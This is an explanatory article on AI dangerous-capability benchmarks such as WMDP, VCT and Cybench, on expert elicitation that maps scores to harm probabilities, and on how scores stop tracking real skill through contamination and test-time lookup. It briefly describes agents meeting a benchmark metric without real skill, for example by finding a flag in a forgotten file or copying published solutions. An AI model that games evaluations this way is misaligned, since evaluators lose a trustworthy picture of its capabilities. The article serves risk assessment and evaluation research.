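# When AI benchmark scores rise without the dangerous skill they were meant to measure

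## Dangerous-capability benchmarks and the harm probabilities attached to them

A dangerous-capability benchmark is a fixed set of automatically graded tasks meant to indicate whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. The harms mostly involve biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. AI developers run these benchmarks on new models and publish many of the scores. The scores help determine who may use a model and under what safeguards. Since 2025, some risk analysts have also asked experts how likely a given harm would be if a model reached a given score, and kept the answers for use with later models.

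Both practices depend on a link between the score and the target skill, the real-world ability the benchmark is meant to measure, such as breaking into a defended network.

In April 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, then the most capable model in cybersecurity that it had released. One of the tests was Cybench, a public collection of 40 hacking puzzles. Anthropic ran 35 of them, ten times each, and the model solved every puzzle on every attempt. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had asked cybersecurity experts how much a model that good at Cybench would help a criminal group. The experts started from a 25% chance that the group would succeed in creating malware without AI. With a model that had mastered Cybench, they put the chance at 40–65%. An analyst can therefore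 combine the 2025 estimates with the 2026 score and assign 40–65% to Claude Mythos Preview.

It is less clear whether the analyst should do so. The experts had to imagine what a model with that score could do. If a later model reaches the score because it saw the solutions during training, the probability applies to a skill the model may not have. In this case, there is separate evidence of real skill. Anthropic reported that the model found unknown vulnerabilities in real software, and outside testers saw it complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But none of that evidence came from Cybench, and Anthropic judged the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" about the strongest models.

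A high score can mean one of three things. The score may never have measured the skill. It may have measured the skill at first and then stopped, a change called decoupling, after which a rise in score no longer indicates a rise in skill. Or score and skill may have risen together, as they probably did with Claude Mythos Preview. The 40–65% probability is defensible only in the third case, and an analyst cannot tell from the score alone which case applies.

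### WMDP, VCT and Cybench

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice exam in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Li, Pan and colleagues spent more than $200,000 developing it (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). They started with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to go through. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know at each stage, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

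The benchmark has "proxy" in its name because a public exam on how to make a weapon would itself help people make weapons. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous kind. For instance, a question about published research on enhanced pathogens stands in for knowledge of how to develop a new virus. They also intended from the start to use the benchmark to test methods of unlearning, which remove selected knowledge from a model that has already learned it.

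Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. They also tested two models, before and after unlearning, on 122 biology questions that they had set aside during development as too sensitive to publish. Each time, accuracy on these questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that accuracy on the public questions predicts accuracy on more hazardous questions of the same format, but it is not evidence about whether accuracy on either set predicts the ability to make a weapon.

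The score also depends on whether the model tries to answer correctly. Evaluators now use a released set of 3,668 questions, fewer than the 4,157 in Li and colleagues' paper. A later revision of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) gives results on the chemistry questions. GPT-4 alone scored 69%. With a protective layer around it and an instruction to answer at random whenever a question touched on hazardous material, it scored 43%, although the underlying model had the same knowledge of chemistry.

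WMDP remains in use. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores for four open-weight models, ranging from 78% to 86% on the 1,273 biology questions and from 65% to 77% on the 408 chemistry questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) presents its chemistry result as a measure of relevant knowledge and states that it does not test the ability to develop or deploy a chemical weapon. If that ability is the target skill, WMDP is one of the benchmarks that never measured it.

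The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gets closer to practice by measuring troubleshooting, which virologists tend to learn from colleagues rather than textbooks. Each of its 322 questions describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next, and 221 include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited these without knowing who had written them, and the organisers removed any that a non-expert could answer with a web search.

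SecureBio then gave virologists questions from the areas they considered their strongest, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists matched that consensus less often than SecureBio had expected. SecureBio thinks language models have absorbed a sort of collective expert opinion from their training text. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, which made SecureBio wonder how long expert answers could serve as the standard.

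A high VCT score is therefore a sign that a model can give good specialist advice about virology experiments. SecureBio points out that the test does not measure hazardousness as such, because it covers standard techniques that laboratories use every day for good purposes, and its designers left out a small amount of material they considered too dangerous. The score also does not show whether a beginner with that advice would succeed in the laboratory.

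*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) adapts 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four professional-standard competitions for use by AI agents. A CTF task is a hacking puzzle in which the solver has to recover a secret string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system or file. Security professionals and students compete at these for prizes and practice. An AI agent is a program in which a language model issues commands to a computer and reads the output to decide on the next one.

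One of the tasks is a website that protects its login with one-time passwords. The source code contains a username and password, and a flaw in how the site checks the type of its input lets an attacker skip the one-time password. An agent that notices both can log in and collect the flag. The agent scores 1 for the correct flag and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it got it.

Cybench appealed to risk analysts because of how it measured difficulty. Each task has a first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition, ranging from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024, these times indicated difficulty for models about as well as they did for people. When Zhang and colleagues tested eight models without hints, the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks. Most attempts at tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes succeeded, and no model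 solved a task with a longer one. A statement such as "this model can solve two-hour tasks" therefore had a fairly definite meaning.

Zhang and colleagues considered well-chosen CTFs effective proxies for real hacking. But they wrote that a CTF usually exercises one skill in a self-contained setting, while a real intrusion may require an attacker to chain several discoveries together. Much of the disagreement in the 2025 expert study was about how well CTFs represent real attacks.

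### How much developers rely on benchmarks

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their biorisk evaluations as of June 2025. By a rough count, benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten evaluations (40%), two of OpenAI's four (50%) and four of Google DeepMind's five (80%). These numbers are small and describe one generation of models. Ho and Berg found no published biorisk results from four other companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

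Relying on benchmarks makes sense because they are easy to rerun and their scores are the only results that outsiders can compare across companies and over time. Descriptions of the alternatives, such as expert attempts to extract dangerous help from a model, often had so little detail that Ho and Berg could not work out what the companies had measured.

Ho and Berg considered VCT much more informative than WMDP, and thought many of WMDP's questions were science-quiz material. But models were already close to the ceiling on nearly all the public biology benchmarks except VCT, and Ho and Berg found it hard to say what this implied. Low scores would have been reassuring, but high scores were consistent both with amateurs being close to able to build a weapon and with a wide gap between answering written questions and doing laboratory work. Anthropic had just put stricter protections on Claude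 Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, and Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified. The decision was a sensible response to an ambiguous score, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how large the danger is.

### Putting numbers on a score

There is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate their frequency. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face a similar problem with rare accidents. One method they use is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability estimates. The structure is meant to counter problems that arise when experts are consulted informally, such as understanding the question differently or deferring to whoever speaks first.

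When the question is conditional on a benchmark result, the exercise produces a score-to-harm mapping, which is a table or curve that gives, for each result *s*, the probability of the harm, P(harm | *s*), or of one step toward it.

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, built such a curve for one step of a cyberattack. In their scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing messages to employees of an S&P 500 company, gets into its systems, installs malware, spreads through the network and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the malware step would succeed. They were to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to the model, either because it had bypassed the safeguards or because it had the model's weights. The 25% baseline for a group without AI came from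 professional forecasters in an earlier study.

To link the step to Cybench, Murray and colleagues picked five of its tasks, all offensive and relevant to malware. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success, assuming it was the hardest task the model could solve. The easiest task is to read a malicious script and find two pieces of text hidden in it. The hardest is to get past a filter that blocks suspicious input to a web application and then run commands on the server behind it.

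The elicitation followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first write down their own estimate with a short reason. They then see each other's estimates and talk to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they need not agree. Finally, each expert gives a revised estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The experts did this in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes per task, half of which was for reading and the first estimate.

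Murray and colleagues invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, but two could not come and two left after the first hour. Seven gave estimates for every task, but the organisers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which leaves five people for the three harder tasks. The experts had worked in two separate groups, and three of the five were in Group A and two in Group B. The averages below are simple means of the final individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published with their paper.

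| Hardest task the model can solve | First solve time | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 h 3 min | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 h 4 min | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 h 30 min | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve through the estimates with a Bayesian method that gives less weight to points on which the experts disagreed. The best models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve tasks of up to about half an hour, which corresponded to a success rate of 30–35%. For models that solve practically all of Cybench, the rate was 40–65%.

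The figures in that range split by group. On the hardest task, the three people in Group A finished at 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both finished at 38%. No participant finished near the overall mean of 58%.

The two groups disagreed about what solving a CTF is evidence of. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical ability, so a model that can do hard technical work would help them a lot, and that the harder tasks seemed nearly as intricate as real malware development. Group B held that a CTF is an isolated exercise, while real malware development is messy and full of interlocking problems, so success on single exercises adds little. They also thought that few criminals know how to get good work out of a language model. One member of Group B raised their estimate by only a point after the last discussion and said the question to ask was "is this challenge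 representative of a real network environment", more than whether the task was hard.

Group discussion may have contributed to the split, since each group heard only its own arguments. The two groups ended the first task with almost the same estimate. On the second task, their members' individual estimates differed even before they discussed it, but each group had already talked through one task by then. With so few people, how they happened to be grouped could also matter a good deal. Still, the disagreement concerns a real question, and Murray and colleagues were right to conclude that building more CTFs would not help. They recommended uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with their other resources alone.

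Harm estimates also did not always rise with first solve time. In Group A, the average fell slightly between the 42-minute task and the two-hour task. One member said the longer task was tedious and required less creativity, so solving it was weaker evidence of a model's usefulness to an attacker. Others asked whether the hypothetical model could solve the task every time or only once, and how well defended the company was. Some participants told the organisers they had felt pulled to raise their estimates from one task to the next simply because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

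Murray and colleagues called the study a pilot and acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They still suggested in their conclusion that others could use the curve to make indicative estimates about future models from those models' Cybench scores. The curve would be of little use if it applied only to the models of early 2025, but extending it to later models assumes that a given Cybench score will continue to represent roughly the same ability.

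### The epidemic forecast

The nearest counterpart in biology is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities would change that risk, assuming the relevant test results had arrived by the first quarter of 2026.

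The median expert estimated the baseline risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

This mapping is cruder than the malware curve because it has a single threshold, so a model that just matches the best team and a model that answers everything correctly both get 1.5%. But it covers the harm itself, so the experts had to account in one number for everything between good laboratory advice and an epidemic: who would want to cause one, whether they could get the materials, and whether the pathogen would spread.

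Most participants expected AI to reach the VCT threshold only after 2030, but it did so within months of the survey. The institute and SecureBio compared o3 with teams of virologists and found that, as of April 2025, it matched the top performers. This was separate from the comparison with individual virologists, in which o3 beat 94% of them. The institute concluded that experts were underestimating current AI. Read literally, the condition has been met, and the median expert is committed to the 1.5% estimate. But experts who thought the result was five or more years away may well have pictured a more capable model than o3, in which case it is doubtful that the 1.5% applies to o3.

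The institute also asked about a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. The median expert put the risk there at 1.25%, a little below the figure for the VCT result. Both medians have wide margins, so their order means little. The experts seem to have seen about as much risk in a written test result as in a large, direct change in what ordinary people could make in a laboratory.

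The estimates also depend on defences. In the influenza scenario, the median fell from 1.25% back to 0.4% when the experts assumed that AI companies had effective safeguards against misuse and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Quoting the 1.5% without saying which safeguards exist therefore leaves out a condition of the estimate.

Such forecasts can also depend on measures other than benchmark scores. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from an increase in the share of science graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute used hypothetical laboratory results instead of a test score. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and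 colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed three core laboratory tasks, against 5% of novices with only the internet. The median forecast risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success thus roughly doubled the forecast risk, whereas the VCT result had raised it fivefold, to 1.5%, in the earlier survey. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, because the later one used a slightly wider definition of an outbreak that also counted a trillion dollars in damage.

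### From one step to total risk

A probability for the malware step is not yet an estimate of damage. SaferAI's method for getting from one to the other appears in Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and has six steps:

1. Choose a manageable number of scenarios that represent the risk, each with a type of attacker, a target and a means of attack.
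2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what a model can contribute. Benchmark scores are the usual candidates.
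5. Have experts estimate how the quantities change with the indicators. This is where the score-to-harm mapping comes in.
6. Combine everything by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each quantity from the range that the experts considered plausible, calculates the resulting damage, and repeats this many times to obtain a distribution.

In its simplest form the calculation is a product. With *N* attackers, *A* attempts each per year, success probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ for the stages, and damage *D* per success, the expected annual damage is

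*R* = *N* × *A* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ × *D*.

The simulation uses distributions instead of single values, but the product shows how an error in one factor affects the result. Suppose AI changed only the malware step. If that step's probability rose from 25% to Group B's 38%, expected damage would rise by a factor of about 1.5. With Group A's 72%, the factor would be 2.9. The disagreement over what a CTF proves therefore changes the dollar estimate by the same proportion as it changes the probability, and so would any error from a score that had stopped tracking the skill. The effect could be greater in a full model, because AI may change several stages and an analyst may infer all the changes from the same few benchmarks.

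The method is meant to support statements of the form "if a model scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion", which a regulator or a company could compare with a limit set in advance. The SaferAI team concede that benchmarks measure capability imperfectly, but they still recommend deriving a lasting relationship between indicators and risk, because panels of suitable experts are hard to assemble and new models keep arriving. Updating the risk estimate for a new model would then require little more than its benchmark scores.

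## What it means for a score to stop tracking a skill

Benchmark scores alone can be used to update a risk estimate only while a point on the benchmark means the same thing from one model to the next. Education researchers met this problem long before AI developers did. When American schools came under pressure to raise scores on particular tests, those scores sometimes rose much faster than pupils' knowledge. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011), a summary of a Harvard research project, calls this score inflation and warns that score gains can be "far larger than the actual gains in student learning".

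Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, argued that traditional ways of validating tests are inadequate for validating gains when the stakes are high. A test may rank pupils quite well within any one year and still mislead about how much they have improved since the year before. AI benchmarks can fail in the same way, so a definition of decoupling has to be about gains.

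### A score in two parts

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as the sum of a model's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. With the target skill in place of general quality, this becomes

*S* = *T* + *A* + *e*.

Here *S* is the score, and *T* is the points the model would earn from the target skill alone. *A* is the benchmark-specific advantage, meaning points from anything that helps on this benchmark but not with the real task, such as having seen the answers. The last term, *e*, is chance error, which averages out over repeated runs.

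If we ignore chance, the gain in score from one model to the next splits in the same way, Δ*S* = Δ*T* + Δ*A*, and Δ*T*/Δ*S* is the fraction of the gain that comes from skill. Decoupling occurs when this fraction falls, so that *A* accounts for a larger share of later gains than of earlier ones.

By this definition, a benchmark-specific advantage is not enough for decoupling. If a tenth of every gain has always come from growing familiarity with the format, then anyone who learned from the early models what ten points are worth has already allowed for it. The trouble starts when the mixture changes, as it does in this invented example:

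| | Score | Points from target skill | Points from benchmark-specific advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 50 | 43 | 7 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 45 | 25 |

An evaluator sees only the score column, which shows two equal gains of 20 points. Skill accounts for 18 points of the first gain (90%) and 2 points of the second (10%), so the score stopped tracking the skill between Model 2 and Model 3. An evaluator who assumed that skill still accounted for 90% of the gain would estimate Model 3's skill at 61 points, when it is 45. At that rate, a model with a skill of 45 would have scored about 52, so Model 3's score of 70 is inflated by about 18 points.

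Model 3 is still the most skilled of the three. An inflated score means that a model is less capable than the score suggests, but the model may still be very capable.

In practice, nobody can observe the values in the two right-hand columns. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, describe this problem for SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix reported problems in real software. A high score may reflect programming ability that carries over to other work, ability limited to this family of tasks, unintended tuning to the test's format and workflow, accidental contamination, or a mixture of these. They know of no standard way to tell which of these explains a given score.

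A very high score may be more suspect than a moderately high one. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people start aiming at it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models this mathematically by treating a measured value as the goal plus a discrepancy. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, an extremely high measurement is more likely to come from a large discrepancy than from real success. This result applies only loosely to benchmarks, because it concerns measures with no upper limit and a percentage stops at 100. It also depends on how the goal and the discrepancy vary, which nobody has established for dangerous skills.

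A decoupled benchmark has lost what psychologists call measurement invariance. A test is measurement-invariant between two groups if people from either group with the same ability get the same score on average. Invariance often fails over time. IQ scores rose through the twentieth century, and *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* adds to the evidence that the tests were often not invariant between generations, so equal scores from different decades need not mean equal ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can claim MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, is invariant between models that developers have fine-tuned to different degrees on different data. Successive models from one company usually differ in this way.

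Still, some evidence suggests that large decoupling is not the norm. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separated benchmarks that developers had probably optimised for from the rest, estimated each model's general capability from each set, and compared the two estimates. It then did the same with many random splits. The differences between the optimised and unoptimised sets were not much larger than those between the random ones. This is reassuring about general capability averaged over many models, but a single hacking or biology benchmark could be badly decoupled without affecting that average much.

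### Problems that resemble decoupling

Some benchmarks never measured the target skill, so Δ*T*/Δ*S* was close to zero from the start. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, mentions tests on biological sequences that a model can pass with no grasp of what the sequences do, by using simple statistics such as their length or the proportions of their chemical letters. Ho and Berg have a similar worry about ProtocolQA, which asks models to find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. It is unclear how much these errors resemble the ones people make, and an attacker could download the correct protocol.

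A benchmark like this can look valid for years, because large models tend to be better than small ones at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) discusses two earlier analyses of benchmark results, in which the average correlation between any two tests was 0.56 across 29 models and 0.73 across 591. If quiz scores and a dangerous skill both improve with model size, the scores will predict the skill fairly well even if the quiz doesn't measure any part of it. The prediction fails when a developer improves one without the other, for instance by training a small model on quiz questions.

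Kearns describes the usual remedy of comparing several tests. The basic statistical model is **x** = *L***f** + **e**, where **x** is a list of a model's benchmark scores, **f** is a shorter list of underlying abilities, *L* records how strongly each score depends on each ability, and **e** is error. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a hacking benchmark correlates with history trivia as strongly as with other hacking benchmarks, there is little reason to think it measures hacking in particular. In the standard analyses, the ability that emerges tends to be a proxy for model size. The method can also mislead when a model has practised a format that several hacking benchmarks share, because its scores on them will all rise together and the analysis will count the gain as an underlying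 ability.

When a benchmark that once measured a skill stops tracking it, evaluators can still use its results for earlier models and may be able to restore it with new tasks of the same type. Such tasks would not fix a benchmark that never measured the skill.

A score stuck at its maximum misleads in the opposite direction. Once a model solves everything, *T* can keep growing while *S* stays at 100, and the simple sum no longer holds. Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task it attempted, so a successor with twice its ability could only match its score. Saturation, where the best models all score close together near the top of a test's range, is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that rated 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated. Small score differences between the top models on those benchmarks are a poor guide to differences in ability,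 though saturation does not make the benchmarks invalid.

Esposito and Zhang put saturation and exposure into one formula. The power of a test item to separate the best models from each other is

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where *θ* is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best current models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how predictable the item has become through contamination or training aimed at the test. The function *φ* is largest when difficulty equals capability. An item therefore becomes useless either because models have outgrown it or because too much of it has leaked, and the two can happen independently. A hard puzzle with a published solution has a high *φ* and a high *z*.

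In their model, losing useful items adds noise to the score while the systematic bias stays constant. Decoupling is a slightly different problem, because the bias itself grows from one AI model to the next. An evaluator can reduce noise by repeating the test, but repetition doesn't reduce bias. If an AI model has memorised the answers, a hundred runs will only measure the same inflated score more precisely.

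Finally, a score can rise together with a real skill when that skill is only one step toward harm. Creating malware, for example, is one of six components in the attack scenario that Murray and colleagues used. If a model becomes excellent at writing malware, a high score on a malware benchmark is accurate, but it would be wrong to treat that one component as the whole attack. If another step succeeds only 2% of the time and AI does nothing to improve it, even perfect malware cannot lift the chance of a successful attack above 2%.

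In biology, the untested steps are mostly physical. Li and colleagues map a biological attack from the idea, through a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, to release. Ho and Berg list two things that existing evaluations barely cover: the manual skill that people acquire by doing experiments, and access to an equipped laboratory. They think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, and they note that people who worry more about the risk could reply that many people already have laboratory access. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, recommends matching tasks to individual steps so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the whole path, but this helps only with steps that a computer can test.

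### Construct validity

The general question is one of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and defines it as how well a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon of interest.

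They divide the path from score to claim into four parts: the phenomenon, the task that stands for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the result. For Cybench, the phenomenon is hacking ability, the task is a set of puzzles, the metric is whether the agent submitted the right flag, and the claim might be that the model would help criminals create malware. Each part can be reasonable by itself but a poor match for the next. For example, an agent that finds the flag in a forgotten file meets the metric without solving the puzzle.

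Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These figures suggest that many benchmark builders assumed their benchmarks were valid. The review covers academic conferences up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so the percentages may not hold for dangerous-capability benchmarks.

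Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, in detail and judge it a generally valid test of mathematics at that level. Yet models do significantly worse on newly written problems of a similar kind, and Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores over the years. GSM8K was a decent test whose scores partly stopped tracking the skill, which shows that evidence of validity from a benchmark's launch can go out of date.

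*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways a measure can fall short. Construct underrepresentation means the test covers only part of the ability. Construct-irrelevant variance means something other than the ability affects the score. WMDP has the first problem by design, since no multiple-choice question can test whether someone can keep a cell culture alive. The second problem, the *A* in the two-part model, is the one that can grow unnoticed after a test is published.

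*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the benchmark. A score supports a conclusion only together with certain assumptions. To conclude that a model will do equally well on more questions of the same kind, it is enough to assume that the test questions are independent of the model, that they are a random sample from one source, and that there are many of them. Contamination violates the first assumption. Even if all three hold, they don't show how well the model would do on a different kind of problem, such as a defended company network instead of a puzzle.

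Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing what must be true for it to follow, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a model with a near-perfect Cybench score would raise a crime group's chance of creating malware to 40–65%. This requires, among other things, that the model solved the puzzles without access to their solutions, that the puzzles resemble the work of creating malware, and that the criminals could get the model to do that work. If the evaluator can support only the first condition, they can conclude only that the model solves unfamiliar puzzles of professional difficulty, which is still worth knowing but doesn't give a probability of harm.

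### Three hard cases

Whether memorisation inflates a score depends on the skill being measured. Bean and colleagues exclude it from reasoning, writing that "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning". But if the target skill is supplying hazardous information, recalling memorised facts is part of that skill. A model that could recite a working recipe for a pathogen would be dangerous even if it understood none of it. Li and colleagues kept hazardous facts out of WMDP for the same reason.

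That decision affects how to judge a model that has memorised WMDP. Because the questions cover facts near the dangerous ones, a good score normally suggests that the model has read widely in the surrounding literature and picked up the dangerous facts too. A model that has memorised only the exam may know the harmless facts it covers but none of the dangerous ones nearby. It may not even know the harmless facts, because a model can learn that the answer to a particular question is C without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Its score therefore overstates its hazardous knowledge, which would not happen if it had memorised the hazardous knowledge itself. Even some of that knowledge would be of limited use to an attacker, since Li and colleagues say that the material on building a pathogen consists mainly of things a low-skilled person can find through routine online sources.

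Test-time lookup is harder to classify. Suppose an agent told to break into a test system searches the web, finds a published exploit (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw) and runs it. If the benchmark was meant to test whether the agent could find the flaw itself, this looks like cheating. But many real attackers do the same to companies that have not installed the latest updates. Li and colleagues point out that discovering a flaw in a valuable target and writing an exploit for it takes great skill and sometimes years, but once someone has packaged the exploit, it becomes widely available.

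Finding and running the exploit is part of the skill of attacking through a known flaw, so points earned that way count toward that skill. The same points belong in *A* when the target skill is attacking through a flaw that nobody has published. In a 2008 interview with Education Week, the testing researcher Daniel Koretz made this distinction for schools, describing improvement on familiar material without improvement on unfamiliar material as score inflation. For the agent, a known flaw is familiar material and a new one is not.

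Looking up the solution to a CTF puzzle deserves less credit than looking up a real exploit, because the solution usually works only on that puzzle. If the published solution includes the flag, the agent can copy it without interacting with the system, which shows little more than an ability to search the web.

A developer might also train a model on thousands of hacking puzzles, none of them from the benchmark. The model may learn methods that work on real systems, as people do when they practise on puzzles. The definition of decoupling does not depend on the developer's intention. If practice raises *T* as much per point of score as earlier improvements did, there is no decoupling. If it mainly teaches the model how puzzle-setters think and where they tend to hide flags, most of the gain belongs in *A*. Mixed results are likely, and a model can finish such training with an inflated score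 and still be considerably more dangerous than before. In the programming experiments by Shibaev and colleagues, training for one type of task carried over little to others, but whether this holds for hacking would need to be tested separately.

### Inflated for which threat

In each of these cases, the same score can be accurate for one purpose and inflated for another. The score of the agent that looks up exploits is accurate if the worry is criminals who attack neglected systems, but inflated if the worry is a spy agency looking for unknown flaws. We can't say whether a score is inflated without naming the skill and the threat. "Cyber capability" is too vague, but an evaluator could check a skill like "finding and exploiting an unpublished flaw in a maintained web server, without human help."

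Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, interpret a low score as suggesting that a model lacks knowledge, but they do not take a high score to show that it is unsafe. A model needs knowledge to help an attacker, but knowledge alone is not enough. Failing a test of something necessary is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks the whole ability, while passing is much weaker evidence that the model has it.

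Inflation weakens a high score as evidence of the skill more than it weakens a low score as evidence of its absence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of models with the dangerous skill score above some line, and so do 20% of models without it. A score above the line is then 4.75 times as likely from a skilled model as from an unskilled one, and a score below it is 16 times as likely from an unskilled model. If contamination then raises the share of unskilled models above the line to 60%, a high score is only about 1.6 times as likely from a skilled model, which makes it very weak evidence of the skill. A low score is still 8 times as likely from an unskilled model.

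A low score can be falsely reassuring. The benchmark-specific part of a score can be negative, as it was for the GPT-4 chemistry system with instructions to answer hazardous questions at random. A low score can also mislead if the test doesn't match the way an attacker would use the model. A model that fails WMDP from memory may be able to look up the same facts with a web browser, so its low score would understate the threat from an attacker who gives it one.

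## Contamination: when the answers are in the training data or online

Published solutions are one of the most common reasons a model gains benchmark-specific points. The model may see them in training (contamination) or find them on the web during the test (test-time lookup). Evaluators cannot tell from the score which one happened, but the two need different remedies.

### How a solution gets into a model

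Benchmarks built from hacking puzzles are easily contaminated. After a competition ends, players post write-ups, which explain how they solved a task and often include the flag. A benchmark builder later puts old tasks in a public code repository, along with the flags other evaluators need for grading. Companies that train language models gather text from the web in bulk, so they may pick up both the write-ups and the repository.

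*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of a benchmark spread to other repositories, forums and derivative datasets. A developer who excludes the original can therefore still train on a copy. Answers can also pass between models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Some developers train on write-ups deliberately. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists a hacking model trained on 300 write-ups from Hack The Box, a popular practice site.

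A language model learns by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually came next. If a document contains a task description followed by its flag, training on that document makes the flag a more likely continuation of the description. After enough copies, the model may produce the flag when it sees the description in a test. Larger models have more capacity to memorise text word for word, so the problem tends to grow with scale.

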